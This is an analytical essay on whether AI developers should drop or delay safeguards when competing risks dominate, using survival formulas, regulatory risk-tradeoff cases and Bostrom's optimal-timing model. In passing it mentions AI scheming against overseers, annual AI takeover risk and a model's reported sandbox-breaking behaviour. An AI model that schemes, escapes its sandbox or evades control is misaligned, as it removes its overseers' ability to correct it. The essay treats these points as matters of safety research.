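# Should AI safety measures be withheld when other deployment risks dominate?

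## When other risks matter more than the one a safeguard addresses

AI developers sometimes have to choose between releasing a finished model now and holding it back for several months to add a safety measure. During the delay, rival companies keep releasing models that may be less safe, and people keep dying of diseases that the new model might help researchers treat. If the dangers of waiting are large and the safety measure removes only a small one, the developer might do better to drop, weaken or postpone the measure. People in AI safety and governance disagree about whether this is ever justified, and some of the tools for answering the question come from medical statistics and the study of regulation.

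Developers already face similar choices. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a company thinks that releasing its new model now would carry a 20 per cent chance of the model causing a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. A few more months of training would cut the chance to 15 per cent, but during those months a rival's model, or a person using one, might cause an equally bad catastrophe. Researchers have begun to model this trade-off. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an extra month of safety research protects all later development but adds a month of exposure while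 the laboratory learns. With the values the paper fits for the start of development, the benefit of a month's learning is about fifty times the harm from the month's exposure. Other values would give a different answer, and much of the dispute is about which values are right.

### The terms

Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard in their glossary as "a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". Examples include filters on a model's answers, limits on who may use it, tests before release and training that shapes its behaviour. Delay also counts when its purpose is safety. Withholding a safeguard means dropping, weakening or postponing one that the developer could have applied.

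A safeguard's target risk is the danger it is meant to reduce. The term comes from the study of regulation, where *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) contrasts it with the "countervailing risks" that a protective measure creates. For AI, the target risk is usually misalignment, in which an AI causes harm by pursuing goals its developers did not intend, or misuse, in which people use an AI to cause harm. Misuse can happen even when the system works as designed.

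A competing risk is another risk that could cause the same kind of loss, or cause it first, and that exists with or without the safeguard. The survey *Mathematical epidemiology* traces the idea to John Graunt, who in 1662 used London's weekly records of deaths to compare the chances of dying from various diseases. Daniel Bernoulli developed it further in 1760 by studying smallpox. Doctors could inoculate people with material from smallpox sores, which usually gave them a mild illness and lifelong immunity but killed a few of them. *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (Gosztonyi, 2021) describes how Bernoulli compared a population exposed to smallpox with one inoculated at birth. He calculated a life expectancy of 26 years and 7 months with smallpox and 29 years and 8 months without it. The gain was only about three years because people saved from smallpox could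 still die of other causes. Bernoulli put the risk of the inoculation itself below 1 per cent and found the procedure well worth it. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert also favoured inoculation, but objected that an average hides that a person is accepting a small chance of dying within weeks in return for extra years that come mostly at the end of life.

Medical researchers now use the term "competing risk" for any event, such as death from another cause, that prevents the event under study from happening. In *Competing risks and the clinical community* (2011), Koller, Raatz and colleagues describe an imaginary trial in which a treatment halves the rate of death from one disease but doesn't affect the rates from other causes. Deaths from other causes go up in the treated group because more patients live long enough to die of them. On the trial's assumed rates, other causes eventually account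 for half of all deaths in the treated group and a third in the untreated group. Researchers who overlook this can overstate what a treatment achieves. Koller and colleagues checked 50 studies in leading journals and found that 35 had mishandled competing risks in some way.

Total risk is the probability of the loss from all sources together, while marginal risk is what one system adds to a stated baseline, such as a world that already has rivals' models in it. If a would-be poisoner can get the same instructions from a model that is free to download, a new model that also gives them has a marginal risk close to zero, even if its answers look alarming in a test. A developer can therefore truthfully report a tiny marginal risk when the total risk is high, and the reported figure depends heavily on which baseline the developer picks.

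### What a safeguard gains when there are two risks

Let a be the probability that the target risk leads to catastrophe, and b the probability that the competing risk does. Assume for now that the two are independent, so that learning whether one has struck would tell us nothing about the other. The chance of escaping both is then the product of the two separate chances of escape:

survival = (1 − a)(1 − b)

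With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, survival is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the total risk is 0.28. (It is slightly less than the sum of the two risks because in some cases both would have struck.) Now add a safeguard that lowers a by an amount D and changes nothing else. Survival rises to (1 − a + D)(1 − b), and subtracting the old figure from the new one leaves

gain = D(1 − b)

For a safeguard with D = 0.05, the gain is 0.045 when b is 0.1 and 0.005, a ninth as much, when b is 0.9. The safeguard works equally well in both cases, but in the second, something else will probably cause a disaster anyway.

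*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives a sharper example of the same arithmetic. Suppose that we have a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, independent one. Raising the 4 to 9 does more good than raising the 40 to 80, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 per cent rather than 3.2. Most people miss this without help. In the paper's first experiment, 783 members of the American public each divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The result may not carry over to AI developers, but it is some reason for them to calculate the overall chance of survival instead of relying on intuition.

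A large competing risk cannot by itself justify withholding a safeguard; the safeguard must also have some drawback. Since b cannot exceed 1, the gain from a safeguard with no drawbacks, D(1 − b), is never negative. A high b shrinks this gain in absolute terms but not as a proportion. With a = 0.2, the safeguard multiplies the chance of survival by 0.85/0.80, an improvement of 6.25 per cent, at every b below 1. When b is below 0.1, the competing risk hardly affects the calculation, because it removes less than a tenth of the gain.

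### Adding a cost

Suppose that the safeguard raises the competing risk by a fraction k of its present level. Delay could do this, if a more careful developer's absence leaves the field to careless ones for longer. The competing risk goes from b to b(1 + k), and survival with the safeguard becomes (1 − a + D)(1 − b − kb). Subtract the original (1 − a)(1 − b), and what remains is

net gain = D(1 − b) − kb(1 − a + D)

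The first term is the old gain, which falls as b grows. The second is the damage done through the competing risk, and it rises with b. They cancel at the break-even level

b* = D / (D + k(1 − a + D))

Withholding the safeguard lowers total risk only when the competing risk is above b*. For the company in the example, a = 0.2 and D = 0.05. If the delay raises the competing risk by a tenth (k = 0.1), then b* = 0.05/0.135, or about 0.37. These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrations and not estimates.

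| Competing risk b | Gain if the safeguard were free | Loss through the raised competing risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 0.37 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.043 | −0.018 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.077 | −0.072 |

The break-even level, b*, is sensitive to k. If the delay raised the competing risk by 2 per cent instead of 10, b* would be about 0.75, and the company should add the safeguard even if another risk were more likely than not to cause disaster. A developer would not know any of these quantities exactly, and the answer depends on all of them. The net gain falls in a straight line as b rises because k is assumed not to vary with b. Under other assumptions, it can curve, or rise before it falls.

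Independence is also an assumption, and a questionable one. Koller and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test it with data on competing risks, and that in medicine it is often unrealistic. In AI, one cause can easily raise both risks. For instance, poor security across the industry would make misuse of every company's models more likely.

### Three reasons for withholding

People who argue for withholding a safeguard because other risks matter more may have any of three reasons, and each needs different evidence.

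One reason to withhold a safeguard is that it gains too little to justify the money, staff time or usefulness lost to it, even if it makes no other risk worse. If we could express that loss as a fixed amount c on the same scale as survival, the developer should withhold the safeguard once D(1 − b) drops below c. Doctors reason this way about very old patients. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive medicine, recommends bowel cancer screening for everyone aged 45 to 75. From age 86, according to its *Colorectal Cancer* (2021), other causes of death probably prevent screening from improving survival enough to outweigh its harms. The same issue arises in surgery. Ichimasa, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Mortality Redefines the Net Benefit of Additional Surgery After Endoscopic Resection*, consider patients from whom doctors have already removed an early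 bowel tumour without an operation. Operating afterwards lowers the chance that the cancer returns, but may take ten years to improve survival. The danger is immediate: in Japanese national data on bowel surgery, 2.2 per cent of patients aged 80 or over died around the time of the operation, against 0.2 per cent of those under 60. The comparison of outcomes with and without the operation is less reliable, because surgeons tended to operate on the fitter patients.

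A different reason is that the safeguard raises another risk, represented by k in the formula. This can apply even when no competing risk is large to begin with. By 1997, passenger airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, according to figures from American regulators that Wiener cites. Wiener accepts that regulators may tolerate some such harm. He says they should aim for the largest reduction in the target risk after subtracting any risk the measure creates, and look for designs that lower both, such as an airbag that adjusts to whoever is in the seat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, see a similar trade-off in AI. Training a system to do what its operators want lowers the risk of misalignment but also makes it a more dependable tool for operators with bad intentions.

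The last reason is that the safeguard worsens the failure it postpones. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up. If some AI failure is bound to happen, and failures do more damage the more powerful the system has become, then a measure that delays the first failure makes it worse. The survival formula cannot capture this argument, because it treats every catastrophe as equally bad and covers only whether one occurs. The argument also doesn't depend on a competing risk. Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which does not obviously make the instruments more dangerous later.

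People often offer evidence for one of these reasons as though it settled another. Evidence that rivals' models are very dangerous shows that b is high, which weakens the case for a burdensome safeguard. But it doesn't establish k, which depends on whether this developer's delay would make those models more dangerous. If k is zero and the safeguard imposes little burden, the developer should add it even at b = 0.9. If rivals would copy the safeguard, k is negative and the case for it is stronger than the simple formula suggests.

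### Five views

One view is that developers should judge a safeguard by its effect on total risk and leave it out if it raises that total. Another is that long delays for safety would let too many people die whom advanced AI could have saved. Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that safety measures make an eventual failure worse, though they offer it as a puzzle that defenders of AI safety must answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hold that many current alignment methods plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and they want better governance and tighter control of AI systems alongside alignment. The opposing view is that a developer should keep its safeguards however large the other risks are, because danger from elsewhere does not excuse harm done by its own system.

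## The view that safeguards should be judged by total risk

People who hold this view would add a safeguard only if it prevents more risk than it creates. The best argument for this view is that a patient who dies because of a cyberattack on a hospital is no better off if the attackers used a rival's AI model. A developer who wants to protect patients should therefore count attacks made with any model. If it counts only attacks made with its own, it might adopt a safeguard that prevents a few of them but leads to a larger number of attacks with other models, so that more patients die.

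### Counting the risks that a safeguard creates

The idea comes from health and environmental regulation. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener collected cases in which efforts to reduce one danger made another worse, such as air pollution controls that produced hazardous solid waste. They called their method risk tradeoff analysis, and other scholars call it risk-risk analysis. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) gives the example of a United States rule that required manufacturers to treat children's pyjamas with a flame retardant called Tris. The rule protected children from fire but raised their risk of some cancers.

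Looking back on the book in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020), Wiener says regulators should list the likely consequences of each option and choose with the aim of lowering overall risk. In his view, studying another side effect is worthwhile only if the answer could improve the decision enough to justify the time and money. He thinks regulators tend to neglect side effects because each agency has its own mission and narrow legal powers, and because the people who suffer the side effects often have no say. An AI company's safety team could make the same mistake, since its job is to make that company's models safe.

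Looking for side effects doesn't always weaken the case for a safeguard. Rascoff and Revesz complain that analysts search for harmful side effects and overlook helpful ones. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to clean the air, also cut deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Wiener replies that the 1995 book had already recommended looking for both. Even a harmful side effect may be tiny. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on ground-level ozone, opponents argued that ozone blocks some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. A federal court ordered the agency to consider this. In 2001 the agency judged the lost protection negligible compared with the limit's health benefits and proposed to keep the limit.

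Wiener makes a partial exception for risks that could end civilisation. Regulators usually correct their mistakes as evidence comes in, but nobody could learn from a disaster of that size. He therefore thinks the case for acting in advance is strongest for these risks. He still wants regulators to check whether a precaution against one catastrophe makes another more likely.

### Safety techniques and safety budgets

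In his 1998 article, Wiener graphs the choice as a "risk protection frontier". One axis shows protection against the target risk, and the other shows protection against the risk the measure creates. The curve marks the best combinations that current technology allows. Making airbags less powerful is a move along the curve, because fewer children die but more adults do. The adjustable airbag moves the whole curve outward.

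The AI safety group Redwood Research uses much the same picture in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. It plots the safety of an AI deployment against its usefulness, and assumes that a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety. One way to make a deployment safer is to improve safety techniques, which pushes the curve outward so that the developer gets more safety for each bit of usefulness it loses. The other is to increase the safety budget, so that the developer gives up more usefulness, perhaps to the point of not releasing a model at all.

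Redwood Research defines safety and usefulness in several ways. In one, safety is the probability that the developer's own AI does not cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the probability that other people do not cause one. These correspond to 1 − a and 1 − b in the survival formula. The matching dangers are action risk, the harm caused by one's own deployment, and inaction risk, the harm that the deployment would have prevented. Usefulness can also mean the developer's speed. For example, a safeguard might slow the developer by 20 per cent, and someone would still have to work out how much danger the slowdown adds.

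This way of thinking suits what Redwood Research calls a "rushed reasonable developer", which has the same values and beliefs as the person who wants safety but can't take as long as it would like. It may have a competitor a year behind and believe that letting the competitor catch up would be disastrous. It will choose the safeguards that remove the most risk for the time and resources they take. Making this developer better at building AI could lead it to put more resources into safety, because each further advance would be worth less to it. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker in practice, since advances spread to other companies through products, new hires and hacking. A developer would also have good reason to accept more inaction risk if it found that its AI was probably scheming, meaning that the AI was hiding its real aims from the people overseeing it.

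Efficient choices are also possible when the developer cares less about these dangers, if someone who does care has influence over it. For example, employees might threaten to resign unless the company spends a certain amount on safety. If they also choose the measures, they will pick the ones they think remove the most risk for the money.

The reasoning fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to quieten critical staff will look for whatever satisfies them most cheaply. Outside assessors will concentrate on dangers they can explain to their audience, while legislators have to name particular measures in advance and may change them after lobbying. A legal limit on the annual risk of an AI takeover would avoid many of these problems, because companies could meet it in the most efficient way. Redwood Research doubts that any government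 will set one. The post's author expects companies to impose a takeover risk of about 10 or 20 per cent a year, and thinks a government that agreed with this estimate would do something far more drastic than argue over the exact percentage.

In such cases, Redwood Research recommends asking for specific measures and weighing how hard it would be to get a company to adopt them. The total-risk test can identify a good safeguard, but companies may be more likely to adopt a weaker one that outsiders can easily verify.

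### How much usefulness to give up

One reader replied to the post by asking why anyone should want a larger safety budget. Someone who cares equally about action risk and inaction risk wants to minimize their total. That person should accept a safeguard that adds one unit of safety if it reduces usefulness by less than one unit, and refuse it if it reduces usefulness by more. A perfectly reasonable developer would already trade usefulness for safety at this rate. Better techniques would still help, but pressing the developer to give up more usefulness would increase the total risk.

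The one-for-one rate is an approximation that works when both risks are small. The survival formula multiplies the two probabilities, so a small unit of safety is worth giving up at most (1 − b)/(1 − a) units of usefulness. For the company in the earlier example, with a = 0.2, this limit is about 1.1 when the competing risk is 0.1 and about 0.6 when it is 0.5. A developer that used the one-for-one rate would add too few safeguards in the first case and too many in the second.

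The reader still favours pushing companies towards safety, judging that leading AI companies currently create more action risk than inaction risk. If a company gave slightly more weight to total risk, most of the improvement would come from making its own deployments safer. Inaction risk might rise a little, but the change would still be worthwhile.

This could reverse if a developer became so reluctant to hand work over to AI systems that it kept people in charge of tasks for which they were too slow. The reader would want the developer to hand over sooner if doing so lowered inaction risk by more than it raised action risk. Advice to "push for safety" therefore depends on a factual claim about which way companies are currently erring, and the reader gives no measurements to support that claim.

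### Ranking three safeguards

A developer usually has a limited budget and several safeguards to choose from. On the total-risk view, it should prefer those that remove the most total risk for their cost.

The same company, with a = 0.2, is considering three measures, whose costs and effects are invented. Delaying release for more training costs $100 million in lost income. As before, it lowers the target risk by 5 percentage points but raises the competing risk by a tenth of its level. Monitoring the AI model in use costs $60 million, lowers the target risk by 2 points and leaves the competing risk unchanged. Giving security tools to other developers costs $40 million. It doesn't make the company's own model safer, but it lowers the competing risk by a tenth. The table shows how many percentage points each measure takes off total risk on its own.

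| Safeguard | Cost | Points removed, b = 0.1 | Per $10 million | Points removed, b = 0.5 | Per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | $100m | 3.65 | 0.37 | −1.75 | −0.18 |
| Monitoring | $60m | 1.80 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Shared tools | $40m | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

With $100 million to spend and a competing risk of 0.1, the company should delay, because delay removes 3.65 points of risk, while monitoring and shared tools together remove 2.6. When the competing risk is 0.5, monitoring and shared tools remove 5.1 points, and delay increases total risk.

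Delay falls from first place to last by the time the competing risk reaches 0.17, well below its break-even level of 0.37. A company could therefore choose delay, correctly expecting it to lower total risk, when spending the same money on another option would lower that risk more.

If none of the measures affected the competing risk, even a large one would not change their ranking. Each measure's gain would shrink by the same factor, 1 − b, so the best measure when b is 0.1 would still be the best when b is 0.9. To rank its options, the company has to know how each one affects dangers outside its own model, and it will usually know much less about those effects than about the model itself.

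### One AI model released in two forms

Developers can sometimes redesign a safeguard so that it does less damage elsewhere. Cybersecurity is an example, because defenders and attackers of computer systems need many of the same skills. When an AI model finds a flaw in a web browser, it helps either the browser's makers or criminals, depending on who sees the flaw first. A filter that blocks such work for everybody stops some attacks, but leaves more flaws in place for attackers who use other models.

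Anthropic has tried to separate the two groups. In June 2026 it released the model described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in two forms. Fable was for general use, and when its safeguards flagged a query, an older, weaker model answered instead. Mythos, with some of the safeguards removed, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. To release Fable quickly, Anthropic set its filters cautiously and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests, though on average they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

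Anthropic has since reduced the burden. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, which could help people make weapons as well as medicines. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new pair that again shares one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that, in early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than version 5.1. Anthropic considers the new filters as robust as the old ones. If it is right, this is the kind of improvement in technique that Redwood Research describes, because users get more work done at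 the same level of protection.

Selective access allows legitimate work that the filters still block for other users. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use it through a product that scans their code for flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the bug-finding results of Mythos 5.1 in Mozilla's scans, according to Help Net Security. Each flaw that Mozilla repairs is one fewer for attackers to exploit, whichever AI model they use.

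The value of this access depends on how much better Mythos is than the models defenders could otherwise use. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic rates the two as roughly level on its other evaluations. But Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, shows Mythos ahead on another cybersecurity test, 76.3 per cent to 67.6. Defenders seem to gain something from using Mythos instead of Opus 5.5, though perhaps less than the Mozilla result suggests.

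The survival formula shows how much selective access can matter. Suppose the competing risk is 0.5 and blocking everyone has the same effects as the delay in the table, cutting the target risk by 5 points and raising the competing risk by a tenth, to 0.55. Total risk would rise by 1.75 points. Suppose the company instead lets approved defenders through. A few may misuse their access or lose control of it, so the target risk falls by only 4.5 points, but the competing risk rises by just 2 per cent, to 0.51. Total risk would then fall by 1.4 points. This narrower safeguard would reduce total risk as long as the competing risk was below about 0.73, compared with 0.37 for blocking everyone. These figures are again invented, but they show why a company should try narrowing a safeguard that raises other risks too much before dropping it.

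Vetting users still leaves the risk that other developers will train their own models on Fable's answers. Anthropic warns that such copies can reproduce Fable's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic has added protections that it previously found to cut the data collected this way by 90 to 99 per cent.

### Who bears the costs

The total-risk test adds up harm without regard to who suffers it, and critics can fairly object that this ignores who benefits from the risk. A developer earns money from a powerful AI model and its users get work done, while a pathogen designed with the model could kill people who have never used it. Graham and Wiener call it a "risk transfer" when a measure moves the same kind of harm from one group to another. Dropping a safeguard can also transfer risk, even when it lowers the total.

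The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University explains that economists begin a cost-benefit analysis by deciding who has "standing", meaning whose costs and benefits count. A defender of the total-risk view can give everyone standing but count a safeguard's cost only where it puts somebody in danger. Lost profit would then matter only if the company would have spent the money on making people safer. A safeguard that cost a company money without making anyone less safe would pass unless it used up money for a better safeguard.

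An analyst can also give extra weight to risks that people have not agreed to run. Wiener remarks that workers who clean up contaminated land take on their risk more voluntarily than nearby residents do, and are more likely to be paid for it. People exposed to a pathogen made with AI are more like the residents. But patients whose treatment comes late because a developer delayed its model did not choose their risk either, so giving extra weight to unchosen risks will not always favour the safeguard.

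If a catastrophe killed everyone, the unequal sharing of harm would matter less, since developers would die along with bystanders. But the benefits of taking the risk would still be shared unequally, and a developer who expected large profits might accept a chance of disaster that others would refuse.

A harder problem is that the developer usually calculates the total risk itself. It pays for the safeguard, and it can easily find reasons to think that rivals are dangerous. Some companies' safety frameworks already let them relax a safeguard if a competitor releases a similar model without one. Rascoff and Revesz found a comparable bias in American regulation, where the White House budget office and the courts gave more attention to a rule's harmful side effects than to its helpful ones. An outside reviewer with access to the company's figures could check whether the developer had counted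 both kinds of side effect. The reviewer could also look at who gets selective access, since a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it harder to qualify than a bank.

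## The view that delay for safety costs too many lives

Delaying AI can lead to deaths it would have prevented, even if its developer has no rivals. About 170,000 people die every day. If AI that could prevent most of these deaths were delayed by six months, about 31 million people would die during the wait.

People who hold this view accept that waiting can make an AI system safer, but they think the extra safety is often worth less than the lives lost by waiting. They are mostly thinking of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which they expect to cure diseases and perhaps ageing. In this case the safety measure is delay, and the competing risk is that people will die of other causes before the AI arrives.

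### When to stop waiting

The most detailed analysis is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It builds on earlier work, including a much simpler 2021 model by Binder, which is the easiest place to start.

Binder weighs state risk against transition risk. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does. People run transition risk once, when they leave that situation. In this case they leave it by launching a superintelligence, which either kills everyone or ends the state risk for good.

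Let d be the hazard rate of the state risk, the chance per year that it strikes given that it has not struck yet. The chance of lasting t years is then e^(−dt). If r is the transition risk at the time of launch, the chance of getting through both is

success = e^(−dt) × (1 − r)

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at the rate d but raises the second factor, because safety research lowers r. The developer should keep waiting while the percentage growth rate of the chance of a safe launch exceeds d, and launch when the two rates are equal.

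Suppose that research lowers the transition risk at a steady rate s, so that r = r₀e^(−st), where r₀ is the risk at the start. The chance of a safe launch, 1 − r, then grows by sr a year, or sr/(1 − r) as a proportion. Setting this equal to d gives the highest risk at which the developer should launch:

acceptable risk = d / (s + d)

If s is 0.1, meaning that the risk falls by about 10 per cent a year, and d is 0.001, the acceptable risk is about 1 per cent. If d is 0.01, it is about 9 per cent. The waiting time is however long research takes to bring r₀ down to that level:

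wait = (1/s) × ln(r₀(s + d)/d)

When the quantity inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the risk is already acceptable and the developer should launch at once. The table uses a hazard of 0.01 and a starting risk of 20 per cent, so launching at once would give an 80 per cent chance of success in every row.

| Rate of safety progress, s | Acceptable risk | Best wait | Chance of success after waiting |
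|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20% | none | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 16.7% | 3.6 years | 80.3% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 7.9 years | 84.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 7.2 years | 88.6% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0 years | 96.1% |

The best wait is longest, about eight years, when the rate of safety progress is a little above 0.1. If progress is slower, the developer gains too little from each year of waiting to justify the danger, and if it is faster, the developer finishes sooner. A short best wait can therefore mean that safety research is going very well or very badly. The value of waiting is a much clearer indicator, since it rises steadily with the rate of progress.

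If the company in the earlier example needs six more months of training to cut its risk from 20 to 15 per cent, the delay improves the chance of success unless the background risk of a global catastrophe is above about 12 per cent a year. Few people would put it that high, though someone who expected a rival to launch a dangerous system within the year might.

Here, unlike in the survival formula, a large competing risk can by itself make the safeguard harmful, because a successful launch would end that risk and each year of delay adds a year of exposure to it.

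### The comparison with surgery

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers the analogy of risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease. The patient's chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill the patient immediately or give them many more years in better health. It may make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for too long.

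He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person alive today has 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At about 0.07 per cent a year, this gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

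(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on whether AI cures ageing. If it didn't, and people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those years were also twice as good. The exact figure of 1,400 years matters much less, since 400 years would still give 90 per cent.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. The impersonal perspective also counts people who might be born in the future, and he leaves it for later work. This choice is surprising because his earlier writing helped persuade many people to worry about human extinction for the sake of future generations.

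### How long the wait should be

The choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of making the system safer first. When Bostrom adds it, he gets a formula very like Binder's. The hazard d is now the average person's chance of dying in a year, 1/40, and m is the lower chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400:

acceptable risk = (d − m) / (s + d)

Only the part of the hazard that success would remove, d − m, is a reason to hurry. If the transition risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is about 19 per cent. The next table gives some waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

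| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

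(At a starting risk of 95 per cent and a yearly fall of 1 per cent, the paper prints 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4.)

If safety research is making no progress, immediate launch is best even at a starting risk of 95 per cent. But the table also supports delay in many cases. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, for example, some delay is best whenever research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year or more. A developer that cited this paper to justify skipping a few months of useful safety work would usually be misreading it.

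In these figures, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as a year now. Many people care less about benefits that come later, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, 40 years of remaining life are worth about 18 years now and 1,400 years are worth about 33, which lowers the 97 per cent threshold to 44 per cent. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and no safety progress, the advice changes from launching now to never launching. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the recommended wait lengthens from 8 months to 2.6 years. Discounting makes little difference when progress is fast, because the waits are short anyway.

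Bostrom then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which favours launching earlier. He also allows for caution, since few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double the years they have left. He does this by counting each extra year as worth somewhat less than the one before, using a figure from research on how people rate longer and shorter lives. People in those studies presumably had ordinary lifespans in mind, so nobody knows how well the figure applies to a life of many centuries.

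With all these adjustments, if research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 1.1 years when the starting risk is 20 per cent and 8.4 years when it is 50 per cent. The risk at launch is still 17.9 per cent in the first case and 20.6 per cent in the second, so a developer who followed the model exactly would launch with about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If research halved the risk every year, that chance would be about 4 per cent.

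### A short pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can then test it directly and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easier problems. If he is right, a month of delay just before deployment is worth more than a month several years earlier.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. The risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five more years and 2 per cent a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent. In the 20 per cent case, the pause roughly halves the risk.

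These pauses end exactly when one of the assumed phases ends, so we can learn little from their precise lengths. If the first burst of progress lasted a year instead of 0.3 years, the short pauses would be longer too. Bostrom gives sensible reasons for expecting rapid early progress but no measurements of it.

The same reasoning can favour building the system sooner. In another scenario, the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year until the system arrives. If the developer could build the system immediately, it would do best to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Only the second half of this advice applies to a company deciding whether to test a finished model for longer, and it favours the extra testing.

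He also examines the value of testing when the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is. He assumes that the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the scenario where the system already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. With faster progress in the third phase, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in both cases because the developer can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. It would have no value if the developer planned to launch regardless of the results.

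A pause might also go wrong in ways the models leave out. Bostrom worries that work could move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or that a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since that needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a company acting alone would not have time for most of the waits in his tables.

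### If people were dying faster or slower

The competing risk may change while a developer waits. Advanced AI that falls short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or bring on a major war. It could also lead to better medicines, though Bostrom expects these to lower the death rate slowly because they would need clinical trials. He therefore thinks the death rate is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly.

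The following table shows how the best pause changes in the scenario where the system already exists. The discount rate is 3 per cent except in the last row.

| Yearly death rate during the pause | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled, to 1 in 20 | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Unchanged, at 1 in 40 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
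| Cut to 1 in 1,400 | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Cut to 1 in 1,400, discount rate 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

A higher death rate shortens the best pause, as this view implies. But even if the rate doubles, the best pause is more than six months when the starting risk is 20 per cent. The competing risk would have to be very large to justify no pause at all.

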